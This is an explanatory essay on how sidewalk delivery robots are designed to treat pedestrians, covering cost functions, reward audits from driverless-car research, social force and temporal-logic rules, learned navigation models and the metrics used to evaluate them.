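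They compared this with an earlier planner that had neither cost, in 15 trials in real buildings with pedestrians walking around the robot. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 20 to 1, time spent in people's personal space fell by about a third, and the robot reached its goal in every trial, up from 80%. But the researchers added both costs at the same time, so the trials don't show how much the perturbation cost contributed.

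Because the comparison is with a stopped robot, a robot that stops in the middle of the passage, leaving 0.5 m on each side, has a perturbation cost of zero, just as if it had waited outside. The robot that blocked Emily Ackerman's curb ramp would also have scored zero. The personal-space cost would penalize some of these cases, but only if the person came close. Hirose and colleagues note that an absent robot could serve as the comparison instead, but they chose a stopped one for simplicity.

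Their model also considers only the nearest moving pedestrian. Adding up everyone's perturbation would make the measure depend on how many people are around, as Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues point out. They also object that the measure ignores the robot's task.

Learning how people react to robots also imposes on bystanders. To collect enough encounters, Hirose and colleagues programmed robots to approach people in university buildings and recorded over 4,000 interactions in 75 hours. The university's ethics committee decided that the study did not meet the federal definition of research with human subjects.

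A simpler check would be to film the passage on days with and without robots. If pedestrians took an average of 7.7 seconds to get through on days without robots and 8.3 seconds on days with them, the robots would be delaying each person by 0.6 seconds on average. The comparison can't guide the robot in a single encounter, but it would show whether the robot's model of the world without robots is roughly right.

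### The people who come next

A robot can also inconvenience people who arrive after it has finished a maneuver. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. When the robot finishes its task, it receives an extra reward for the situation it leaves behind:

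R = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected future reward of others

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ can make the robot anything from selfish to selfless. (The original formula also discounts future rewards.)

Suppose the robot can wait at the mouth of the passage or 2 m further back, which takes it 3 seconds longer. If it waits at the mouth, 99% of the people who come next lose 1 second, but the other 1%, who use wheelchairs, lose 60. The expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 60 ≈ 1.6 seconds. With both coefficients at 1, that is less than the robot's 3 seconds, so it waits at the mouth.

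Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that uses the worst case instead of the average. With this version, the comparison is between 60 seconds and 3, so the robot moves back. That fits the argument for capping what a robot may impose on anyone. Another version gives the robot no credit for making things better than they were at the start, so that it learns to avoid harm without learning to meddle.

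These formulas need estimates of what other people want to do next, which a sidewalk robot can only guess. The experiments took place in a simple grid world where agents shared tools and a key, so they show that the idea works in principle. A robot that is rewarded only at the end may learn never to finish if it expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind, unless every extra step is also penalized.

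### An audit of driving rewards

The best evidence of how badly researchers can set these numbers comes from research on driverless cars. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020 and studied ten of them in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. Most of these systems learned to drive in simulators, so the audit describes research practice at that time, not cars on today's roads.

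The first test compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards that could be tested, seven gave the crashing car a higher score. One of these gave up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and deducted 10 for a collision. Apart from ending the trip, a crash therefore cancelled only the points that a car could earn in 0.2 seconds of good driving.

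For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which the reward makes driving and staying parked equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a trip and p is the chance of success. The most cautious reward came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. A successful trip scored −31, staying parked until time ran out scored −120, and a crash scored about −2,342. (The audit prints −516 for the crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but its result matches −2,342.)

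Solving for p gives 96.2%, so the reward favors driving even if the car crashes on almost 4% of its trips. Each trip was 40 m long, so that rate equals one crash per 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. The most cautious reward would permit about 2,000 times as many crashes as that estimate. The comparison is rough because police never hear about many minor collisions, but those could hardly account for a 2,000-fold difference.

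One reason to keep collision penalties small is that a car crashes constantly early in training, and it can learn from a large penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

The same test works for a sidewalk robot. Suppose a completed delivery scores 50 points more than staying in the depot, and a collision scores 100 points less than staying. Sending the robot out then gives a higher average score than keeping it in, even if it hits somebody on almost one trip in three. For staying in to score higher whenever the robot would cause more than one collision per 50,000 deliveries, the collision penalty would have to be about 2.5 million points.

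Later papers suggest that the problem persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards were often poorly formulated, lacked common standards and ignored the driving context, and called for a framework to validate them. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes doing part of this validation with a formal model of the reward, which engineers can check for errors before training. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues for arranging the objectives in a hierarchy, much as rulebooks do. These methods are promising, but a formal check can only confirm that a reward matches the engineer's intentions, so somebody still has to decide how many collisions are acceptable.

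### Who chooses the numbers

Engineers choose the weights, often by trial and error. Eight of the research teams in the audit described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with how the car drove. Sun and colleagues admit that the weight on courtesy is hard to set. Weights can also be learned from human behavior, but Sun and colleagues warn that we may not want a car to copy the way people drive.

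Tuning of this kind can produce a robot that behaves well on its test routes even though nobody has decided how much weight to give a collision. Censi and colleagues, who were building a commercial product, wanted public debate and national regulation, rather than engineers, to determine the main rules on safety and liability and their order of priority. They would leave the remaining details to manufacturers.

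No sidewalk robot company appears to publish its weights. Among developers of road vehicles, nuTonomy came fairly close. Censi and colleagues disclosed that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They ranked human safety highest and comfort and progress lowest, but noted that their examples were illustrative and not the company's exact specification.

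A company could more usefully publish what its robots do in a set of standard encounters than the weights alone. SACSoN's weights of 10 and 100 mean little to anyone who doesn't know how SACSoN measured perturbation and personal space. The company could state, for example, how long its robots will wait at a 1.6 m passage, and how fast and how close they will pass if they go in. It should also state the collision rate at which its planner would keep a robot in the depot.

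## Should social norms be written as rules or learned from people?

Two friends stand talking on a wide sidewalk with 2 m between them. A robot 0.6 m wide could drive through the gap at 1 m/s with 0.7 m to spare on either side, which satisfies the clearance rule for a thin crowd. Most people would walk around the pair instead. A robot will do the same only if its software contains this norm. Engineers can write the norm as a rule or train the software on examples of how people behave.

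### Walking as a balance of forces

The best-known written model of walking is much older than delivery robots. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described pedestrians as if forces pulled them towards their destination and pushed them away from walls and other people. They wanted to simulate crowds, but a robot's planner can use the same equation to choose its own movements:

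acceleration = (v₀ − v)/τ + pushes from people + pushes from walls

Here v is the pedestrian's current velocity and v₀ is the velocity they would choose on an empty street. The constant τ, set at 0.5 seconds, controls how quickly they return to it. The push from another person is the slope of this curve:

V = 2.1 × exp(−b/0.3), where 2b = √((d₁ + d₂)² − s²)

Here d₁ is the distance to the other person, d₂ is the distance to where that person will be in two seconds, and s is how far they walk in that time. Anyone in the stretch that the person is about to walk through has a small b, which means a strong push. People outside a 200° field of view count half as much.

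For a robot travelling at its preferred speed of 1 m/s, one step of the calculation looks like this:

1. Someone 2 m ahead and 0.5 m to the left is walking towards the robot at 1.3 m/s, so s is 2.6 m.
2. The distances d₁ and d₂ are 2.06 m and 0.78 m, which makes b 0.57 m.
3. The slope of the curve at that point gives a push of 0.26 m/s² backward and 1.13 m/s² to the right.
4. After 0.1 seconds, the robot is moving forward at 0.97 m/s and to the right at 0.11 m/s. The first term of the equation now starts to pull it back towards its original course.

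If the same person were standing still, the push would be less than 0.01 m/s², and the robot would carry on almost unchanged.

In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, people walking the same way formed lanes, and two groups took turns at a narrow door, although the equations have no terms for lanes or turns. They have no term for conversations either, so if a robot using them heads for the middle of the gap between two friends who are talking, the modeled sideways pushes from the friends cancel out and the robot drives straight through.

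### Rules that software can check

Engineers deal with such cases by adding explicit norms. *SoGuDiff* (2026), which describes a planner with adjustable social styles, lists passing on a consistent side, resolving head-on encounters, respecting groups and moving legibly. According to *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023), some planners forbid the robot from entering a circle around each person, and others adapt to children, adults and older people. One sets its distance partly by gender, a choice that has little support in research on personal space.

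Pure conventions are the easiest norms to write down. Francis and colleagues point out that following the local custom of keeping left or right prevents conflicts, even though neither side is better in itself. A company that moves its robots from the United States to Japan can change the side with one setting.

Norms about timing are harder to state precisely, and this is where temporal logic helps. It is a formal language for conditions over time, such as "the robot must reach the goal pose within 10 seconds", an example from Ruo, Sabattini and Villani (2024), in *CBF-Based STL Motion Planning for Social Navigation in Crowded Environment*. Two sidewalk norms could look like this:

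G (d < 1 → v ≤ 0.5)

G (blocking a ramp → F[0,5] ramp clear)

G means "always", and F[0,5] means "at some moment in the next 5 seconds". The first formula requires the robot to stay at or below 0.5 m/s whenever it is within 1 m of a person. The second gives the robot 5 seconds to leave a curb ramp, a requirement that the robot that blocked Emily Ackerman's way would have violated.

Signal temporal logic, the version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives a score for how far a robot stayed within a rule or broke it. Suppose a robot must always stay below 0.5 m/s near a person, and its measured speeds are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 m/s. The margins below the limit are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The score for an "always" rule is the lowest margin, which here is −0.1. A planner can use the score to choose safer movements in advance. Ruo and colleagues used a similar approach in simulation, where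 a robot guided a visitor to a series of places within set times while keeping the visitor in view.

A separate program can check the same formulas while the robot drives. *Engineering Reliable Interactions in the Reality-Artificiality Continuum* (2020) explains how such a monitor reads a stream of time-stamped data and returns "true", "false" or, in some versions, "unknown". "Unknown" is useful on a street, where a parked van may hide the ramp. But the monitor depends on the robot's perception. It can check a rule against driving between people in conversation only if other software has identified who is talking to whom.

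### Learning from what people do

One way to learn a norm, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the cost function that would explain people's choices. Suppose pedestrians nearly always accept a 2-second detour to avoid walking between two people who are talking, but accept a 6-second detour only half the time. At 6 seconds they are indifferent, so interrupting the conversation must be about as bad for them as 6 seconds of delay. An engineer can put that weight into the robot's cost function.

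Real systems infer several weights from many recorded paths. Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) did this for pedestrians, with a model that covers both which side people pass on and the exact path they take. The result is still a formula that people can read. But the method can only weigh features that somebody has listed, so if nobody lists conversations, the software can't learn to avoid interrupting them.

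Reinforcement learning needs no recordings, because the software can practice in simulation. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk but straightforward to specify what they should not do. They trained a robot to respect norms such as passing on the right, and it then drove at walking speed among many pedestrians. This method still relies on written norms, because an engineer writes the norm into the reward and the robot learns only the movements.

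Imitation learning depends more heavily on examples. A model is given the robot's sensor recordings and learns to reproduce what a human operator did next. The SCAND dataset, the Austin campus recordings used earlier to measure clearance, contains 8.7 hours of driving over 25 miles. Four people steered a wheeled robot and a four-legged one through crowds, trying to behave considerately.

Companies have far more driving to learn from. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine navigation models in simulation, four of them trained on 50 to 1,000 hours of human-steered sidewalk driving. Three of the researchers are affiliated with Coco Robotics, but nothing indicates that Coco's street robots run these models. In each test, the robot had to travel a short distance without hitting anything or leaving the sidewalk.

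| Situation | Average success of nine models | Success of the model with 1,000 hours of sidewalk data |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | 39% | 82% |
| One person standing in the way | 32% | 83% |
| People in conversation | 17% | 48% |
| A queue | 12% | 35% |
| Someone approaching head-on | 17% | 16% |
| Someone crossing from the side | 20% | 35% |
| Someone overtaking the robot | 43% | 95% |
| Pedestrians on a crosswalk | 4% | 0% |
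| Someone gesturing to the robot to stop | 2% | 4% |

More training data clearly helped the robot follow the sidewalk, but it didn't reliably improve how the robot dealt with people. A model trained on 100 hours of data succeeded in 44% of the head-on encounters, well ahead of the model trained on 1,000 hours. The 1,000-hour model also failed 0.68 times per 100 m on long routes, or about 14 times in a 2 km delivery. The simulated pedestrians follow fixed scripts and don't always cooperate. Real people might have prevented some of the collisions by stepping aside, which would have improved the robot's results without making it more considerate.

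### Models that judge a scene

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words. They have learned from a lot of material about human life, so they may recognize a photographer or a queue without robot-specific training. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a conventional planner proposes three to six collision-free paths, and a vision-language model picks the most considerate one. The researchers trained this model on 4,851 campus images from SCAND, for which a larger model, GPT-4o, had chosen the best path.

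The researchers staged four scenes with a four-legged robot: a worker on a ladder, two people talking as they walked, two people taking photographs, and a queue at a vending machine. The system stayed out of every area it was supposed to avoid. ViNT, a navigation model whose training data included SCAND, spent an average of 12 seconds in the danger zone around the ladder and more than 3 seconds between the photographer and the subject. Training on examples of people driving robots considerately evidently hadn't taught ViNT these norms.

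Each system had only three trials per scene. The researchers also had to write the norms down before they could score any system, for example by defining the danger zone as a square 1.8 m across. So although their system learned its judgement, the test measured how well it followed a written rule.

A broader test gave less favorable results. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 crowded SCAND scenes, such as whether a pedestrian was in the robot's way. At least five people answered each question. The score is the chance that an answer matches a randomly chosen person's.

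| Who answered | All questions | Social questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten rules using people's positions | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Best model overall (o4-mini) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the rules' narrow win may not last. The top row shows a limit that will matter for longer. People looking at the same scene often disagree about what is going on, so even the most popular answer matches only about three people in four.

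Slow answers are a more immediate obstacle. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) puts typical delays at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, while a robot's motion control needs an update about every 0.1 seconds. *LISN* (2025) measured 1.75 seconds for one such system, compared with about 5 milliseconds for a planning step. A sidewalk robot at its top speed of 2.24 m/s travels nearly 4 m in that 1.75 seconds. Smaller models are faster, but *HRIBench* (2025) found that they lacked basic perceptual abilities that a robot needs around people.

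Published results can hide this problem. According to *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026), most benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written directions freeze the simulated pedestrians while the model computes. On a real street, a pedestrian walks about 5 m during a 4-second delay. Some developers now train robots to handle the delay. The robot in *TIC-VLA* (2026), for example, learned to drive with advice that was 0 to 10 seconds old.

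### The case for each approach

Written rules have the advantage that people outside the company can read them. If the law requires a robot to yield, a lawyer can compare the planner's rule with the statute, and an inspector can stage an encounter to see whether the robot obeys. When it doesn't, an engineer can find out whether the rule was wrong, the sensors missed someone or a higher-ranked rule took priority. Most companies seem to have preferred written rules in 2023 for these practical reasons. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (Raj, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported that most robots in real-world service still ran conventional planners, which their makers could test and debug.

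Learning norms from people is attractive because most good manners have never been written down. Pedestrians give a swinging bag a little extra room without thinking, though nobody has a rule for the distance. Customs also vary between places. *ACME* (2026), a dataset covering several cultures and types of robot, assumes that people follow such norms implicitly and that the norms depend on culture and context. An engineer who tried to list them all would miss many, and would probably miss the most in the places they knew least.

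### When an ordinary planner is good enough

Raj and colleagues tested how often a robot needs learned manners. They replayed the SCAND recordings to four conventional planners, giving each a destination 10 m ahead of the robot. They counted a planner's path as socially compliant if the largest gap between it and the human operator's path was under 1 m.

The best planner, `move_base`, met this standard in over 80% of scenarios. It is a standard program that treats people as ordinary obstacles, yet it beat three planners with special provisions for humans. In about 5% of scenarios, the conventional planners' paths were more than 3 m from the operator's. Raj and colleagues examined 50 of these scenarios and found that they often required reasoning that the planners lacked, for example about how to get past a line of waiting people.

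The 80% figure shows that ordinary planning finds roughly the right route most of the time, but it doesn't show that four in five pedestrians would be happy. A robot that passes 0.5 m from someone, measured between centers, would count as compliant even if the operator had left 1.1 m. In the corridor experiments, that difference changed comfort ratings by more than two points out of seven. The comparison also ignores speed, so a planner could follow the right path much too fast and still count as compliant. Some paths that counted as failures may have been polite, because there is often more than one good way around a person.

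A model trained to imitate the operators matched their paths more closely than `move_base` did on SCAND data it hadn't seen. But on new encounters staged in a laboratory, the model's performance dropped sharply, while `move_base` performed as well as before. The researchers therefore built a hybrid. A classifier predicts whether the conventional plan will be good enough, and the robot switches to the learned model when it won't. If the robot comes too close to an obstacle, the conventional planner takes over again.

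People then met two robots in person, with ten participants in each of three situations, and rated them out of 5.

| Robot and situation | Conventional | Learned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Four-legged, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Four-legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
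| Four-legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid won four of the six comparisons and came within 0.2 points of the winner in the other two. The learned model by itself had the lowest average, partly because it often got lost after avoiding someone.

This was an early, simple imitation model, and newer ones do better in some tests. *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score the objects around a robot and feeds the scores into a conventional planner. On 83 SCAND recordings, its paths were on average 0.55 m from the operator's, compared with 0.60 m for CityWalker, which learned from videos of people walking through cities. The researchers then used each system to drive a robot six times along a crowded 150 m campus corridor.

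| System | Average time to finish | Time within 0.3 m of any obstacle | Times a supervisor had to step in, over six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional obstacle avoidance | 392 s | 11.9 s | 2 |
| Social force model | 352 s | 4.4 s | 16 |
| CityWalker | 403 s | 16.6 s | 24 |
| Fang and colleagues' path selection | 518 s | 10.2 s | 21 |
| G2-Nav | 278 s | 6.9 s | 0 |

The social force model kept the best distance, but partly by driving down the middle or trying to turn into an off-limits parking lot. Conventional obstacle avoidance needed far fewer rescues than CityWalker, though it stopped abruptly in front of people. Fang and colleagues' system had won its own test but did badly in this one. However, Liao and colleagues ran it with a general-purpose online model that took 4 seconds per answer instead of the specially trained one. Systems tend to win the tests their own developers design,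 so a city should give little weight to such rankings until someone independent has repeated the tests.

The newest general-purpose approach doesn't always perform best, either. *DPed-VLN* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for following directions through simulated crowds, and a purpose-built model trained to account for pedestrians reached its destination more often than adapted vision-language models.

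### Are human manners right for a robot?

Both approaches usually start from how people treat each other, but pedestrians leave a robot more room than they leave each other when they can. A robot is also often heavier than it looks and can't apologize. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) notes that the appropriate norms change with the type of robot and the context. A planner trained on recordings of pedestrians would learn to pass about 0.25 m from strangers, which suits two people who can both turn their shoulders but is too close for a 45 kg robot.

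Recordings of human-steered robots avoid part of this problem, because the operator can allow for the robot's size and the public's reaction. But operators also make debatable choices. In one of the scenes where the conventional planners failed, the operator approached a line of people and expected them to make room. Raj and colleagues treat this as the right choice. For anyone in the line who can't easily move, going around or waiting would have been more considerate. A model that copied the operator would learn to rely on people's willingness to move, even though no engineer had decided that it should.

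### Common conduct and good conduct

An imitation model learns what people did, whether or not they should have done it. If operators with a delivery deadline squeeze past pedestrians in one encounter out of ten, a model trained on their recordings learns that too. Fang and colleagues told GPT-4o to follow the conventions "that most people obey daily", which fairly describes common conduct, but most people also block curb ramps now and then.

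Averages make this worse for people who rarely appear in the data. Suppose 1% of the people a robot meets use wheelchairs, as in the imagined district. In 5,000 training examples of one person each, about 50 would show a wheelchair user. A model that handled all 50 badly and everyone else well would be 99% accurate, and its developers might never notice the problem. They could collect more examples of wheelchair users or give the existing ones extra weight. But first somebody has to decide that wheelchair users need special protection, and that decision is a written norm even if it ends up in the training data.

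The disagreement that Munje and colleagues found creates a similar difficulty, because a model trained on the most common answer learns the majority's view of when a robot is in the way. People who walk slowly or see poorly may have good reasons to answer differently.

An engineer can write a bad norm as easily as an operator can demonstrate one, and a rule that ignores wheelchairs will fail every wheelchair user in the same way. But a disability group can read the rule and object before anyone gets stuck.

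### Unfamiliar situations and correcting mistakes

A planner that follows written rules stays predictable in new situations. If it has no rule for ladders, it will drive past one at its usual clearance, which is rude and possibly dangerous. Learned models fail in more varied ways. In Fang and colleagues' tests, a model trained by reinforcement learning hit a ladder, and ViNT got stuck against a wall while trying to get around a queue. Vision-language models cope better with unusual scenes, but Fang and colleagues' model uses only the current image, so it can miss the end of a long queue. Liao and colleagues warn that theirs may give every object the same score, which makes the robot too cautious.

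Rules are easier to correct. If residents complain that robots wait on curb ramps, an engineer can add the 5-second rule, test it and send it to the whole fleet. With hundreds of rules, a new one may conflict with an old one, but engineers can search for conflicts before release.

To correct a learned model, developers need new examples and another round of training. Liu and colleagues retrained a model on simulated examples, with corrections from a conventional, hand-written "expert planner". In simulation, its success rate rose from 14% to 69% at crosswalks and from zero to 49% at stopping for gestures. In a small real-world trial, the rates rose from zero to 40% and 50%. After retraining, developers also have to repeat all their earlier tests, because retraining can change behavior that was fine before.

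A vision-language model seems to combine the advantages of written rules and learned norms, since its instructions are in ordinary English. G2-Nav's prompt instructs the model to rate each obstacle from 1 to 5, and a city official could read it and suggest a change. But the model may not follow the new wording, so an instruction in a prompt is less binding than a rule, and someone still has to test what the robot does.

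Bystanders can't correct either kind of system themselves. If a robot blocks a woman's path, she has to persuade the company that something is wrong, which is easier if she can point to a broken rule than if she has to dispute a model's average performance.

### Learned behavior inside written limits

Many recent designs combine the approaches. In simplified form, the scheme that Cai and colleagues describe is:

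minimize L(path), subject to the written limits

L is a cost that includes learned judgements, such as how rude a given path would be. The limits are hard constraints on factors such as collisions and clearance, so the learned judgements can't override them.

The division also helps with the delay, because the fast planner enforces the limits many times a second and uses the latest output from the slow model. In G2-Nav, a new object gets a medium score of 3 until the model has assessed it. A separate check covers the strip the robot will drive through in the next 1.5 seconds. If the laser sensor finds something there that the software hasn't identified, the planner adds a high penalty and the robot reacts at once. This happened about 20 times an hour in the campus corridor.

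With a 4-second delay, the system kept about 82% of the benefit of the model's advice, measured by how closely its paths matched the operators'. But the live robot never exceeded 1 m/s, and a delivery robot at top speed would travel 9 m during that delay. G2-Nav's safety check is also only a penalty, so other costs could in principle outweigh it. Liao and colleagues suggest adding safeguards, such as a control barrier function, and a robot on a public sidewalk would need such a safeguard.

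Engineers can also build written limits into the training. Shamsah and Zhao (2023), in *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Navigation*, trained a planner for a two-legged robot on recordings of crowds, using temporal logic specifications to keep the robot's steps safe. They tested it in simulation. This kind of training makes violations rarer, but a robot among real people should also have a check that runs while it moves.

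Limits can't express everything that matters to bystanders. Suppose a robot follows a woman home at night, staying 3 m behind her for 400 m because the sidewalk is too narrow to overtake. She may be frightened even though the robot obeys the limits on speed and clearance and the earlier rule about waiting for a wider place to pass. Once somebody notices the problem, an engineer can write a rule for it, for example that a robot may follow the same person for at most 30 seconds before it stops or takes another street. But limits only cover problems somebody has already thought of, and they can only refer to things the robot can detect.

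The learned model can fill some of these gaps if it can only make the robot more careful. The written rule would set a minimum clearance, and the model could increase it near a ladder or a photographer. G2-Nav does not work this way, because its model can give a pedestrian a score of −1, which attracts the robot and makes it follow that person. Following people is efficient in a crowded corridor, but the woman walking home would not want a robot to follow her.

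A model that can only add caution will sometimes add too much, and if it rates every path as rude, the robot will stand still. The earlier rule that a robot must turn back or call a remote operator after waiting 30 seconds would limit the delay.

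## Do the usual metrics capture what bystanders experience?

Engineers who write rules for a robot's behavior and those who train it both need to test whether a new planner treats people better than the old one. Asking everyone a robot passes would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly compute scores from recordings of how the robot and nearby people moved. These scores reliably detect collisions and close passes, but they are much worse at showing who had to get out of whose way.

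### The standard measures

Francis and colleagues recommend reporting a broad set of measures. Seven common ones are:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Trips that reach the destination in time ÷ all trips |
| Path efficiency | Average of S × L / max(P, L) over all trips |
| Collision rate | Collisions ÷ trips |
| Minimum distance | Smallest value of d during a trip |
| Intrusion share | Time during which d is below a chosen limit ÷ length of the trip |
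| Time to collision | Time until d would shrink to R if both kept their speed and direction |
| Jerk | Change in acceleration per second, da/dt |

For path efficiency, S is 1 if the trip succeeds and 0 if it fails, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the length of the route the robot took. In the other formulas, d is the distance between the centers of the robot and the nearest person, R is the distance at which their bodies touch, and a is the robot's acceleration.

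Papers can use "intrusion" to mean different measures. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) counts the share of time the robot spends within a safety distance of any pedestrian. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, instead count the time a robot spends in places where people are predicted to be next. A robot that cuts across someone's path 2 m ahead of them may intrude by the second definition but not the first, so intrusion figures from different papers often can't be compared.

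### Two encounters that score alike

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide start 10 m apart on a wide path, and each heads for the other's starting point at 1 m/s. In one run, the pedestrian walks straight on. After 1 second, the robot starts to move aside, shifting 1 m sideways over the next 2 seconds, and it returns to its line once they have passed. In the other run, the robot drives straight on and the pedestrian makes the same detour.

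| Measure | Robot moves aside | Pedestrian moves aside |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Yes |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum distance | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Share of time within 1.2 m | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Shortest time to collision | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| Robot's path efficiency | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robot's jerk | Above zero | Zero |

Only path efficiency and jerk differ between the runs, and both are better for the robot that left all the avoiding to the pedestrian. The distance measures can't distinguish the runs because the distance between the robot and the pedestrian doesn't show which of them moved aside.

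Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, make this criticism and propose two measures to fix it. Both start from the conflict potential, which depends on how close the two would come if neither changed speed or direction:

CP = max(0, 1 − p/R)

Here p is the predicted closest distance between their centers. CP is 1 when they are heading straight for each other and 0 when they would just miss. Conflict Intensity adds up CP over time, so it is low when somebody resolves the conflict early. Responsibility measures each side's share in resolving the conflict. At every moment, it compares the actual CP with what CP would have been if that side had kept its previous velocity. It then adds up the reductions in CP and divides the total by the initial CP.

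In both runs above, CP is 1 for the first second. When the robot or the pedestrian starts to move aside, p jumps to 1.9 m, far more than the 0.55 m at which they would touch, so CP drops to 0. Conflict Intensity, counted until they pass, is therefore 1 in both runs. Responsibility is 1 for the robot and 0 for the pedestrian in the first run, and the reverse in the second. If the robot had waited until the third second to move, Conflict Intensity would have been 3, though they would still have passed about 1 m apart.

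Wenzel and Probst simulated a similar meeting, in which a robot and a person start 20 m apart and each either avoids the other or keeps going regardless.

| Measure | Neither avoids | Only the person avoids | Only the robot avoids | Both avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clearance | 0 m | 1.18 m | 1.18 m | 1.54 m |
| Time in personal space | 12% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Robot's highest jerk | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
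| Conflict Intensity | 10.26 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| Responsibility (robot, person) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When neither simulated body avoided the other, they passed through each other. Yet the share of time spent in personal space was only two percentage points higher than when both made room, because two people who pass politely also spend a moment close together.

A robot earns no credit on Responsibility for merely stopping in front of someone. If it halts in the pedestrian's path, p stays at zero until the pedestrian walks around it, so the pedestrian gets all the credit. The robot that blocked Emily Ackerman's curb ramp would have scored zero. Slowing down does count when paths cross, because it lets the other person pass first. In a simulated right-angle crossing where one side slowed down and the other veered away, the two shared the responsibility almost equally.

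The measure still misses anyone who steps aside before the robot's sensors detect them, because that leaves no conflict to measure. An equal split also isn't always fair, since moving aside is far harder for a wheelchair user than for a robot. Wenzel and Probst tested both measures only in simulation and didn't compare them with people's ratings, so nobody knows yet how closely Responsibility matches what pedestrians resent.

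### A metric learned from ratings

A learned metric is a model trained to predict people's ratings of robot behavior, rather than a formula that researchers choose. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained one, called SN26, to rate whole trips.

They collected 4,427 recordings of a robot's movements, 182 from real robots and 4,245 from simulators, and made further versions by removing walls. Raters watched an overhead video of each trip, along with a description of the robot's task, and scored the trip on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good").

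Forty-nine people took part in the survey, which included 15 control questions that everyone was supposed to answer, five of them twice. The researchers dropped 15 people who had not answered them all, and another 12 whose answers were too inconsistent with each other or with the group's. The remaining 22 rated 4,402 trips.

The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a trip step by step and carries information forward. It has four layers of 256 units each, and a smaller network turns the final state into a score. At each step it receives three kinds of input:

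- the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to its goal
- many of the usual measures, such as collisions, distances to people and objects, and time to collision
- ten numbers about the task, such as its urgency and risk, which a language model estimates from the written description

The researchers tested SN26 on 211 trips that were not used to develop it. The table shows how closely its scores and those of some common measures followed the human ratings. A Pearson correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no such relationship. The Spearman correlation compares only rankings.

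| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Success | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Path efficiency | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Minimum distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |

SN26's scores account for about 64% of the variation in ratings (0.797²), compared with 17% for the best single measure. Intrusion and minimum distance both have a stronger rank correlation with the ratings than a linear one. For minimum distance, this may be because extra room stops mattering beyond a certain point, as it did in the corridor experiments.

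The comparison favors SN26, however, because it tests a model that combines dozens of inputs against one measure at a time. A fairer comparison would use a simple weighted sum of the usual measures, fitted to the same ratings. If that sum reached 0.7, say, a city might prefer it because anyone could see why a robot had scored badly.

### How far the learned metric can be trusted

SN26's training data cover only furnished rooms with sides of 6 to 10 m and robots moving at no more than 2 m/s. On a sidewalk, a robot moving at 2.2 m/s may need to start moving aside at about 16 m, which is longer than any of those rooms. The model therefore could not have learned how much people value such an early move.

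Selecting raters is a harder problem. The researchers dropped people who contradicted themselves, which makes sense, although five repeated questions are few to judge them by. They also dropped people who disagreed with the group, which is riskier. They required little agreement, so they removed only strong outliers. But some outliers may be people whom the robots affect more, so it would be better to keep raters who are consistent but disagree with the group, and report their ratings separately.

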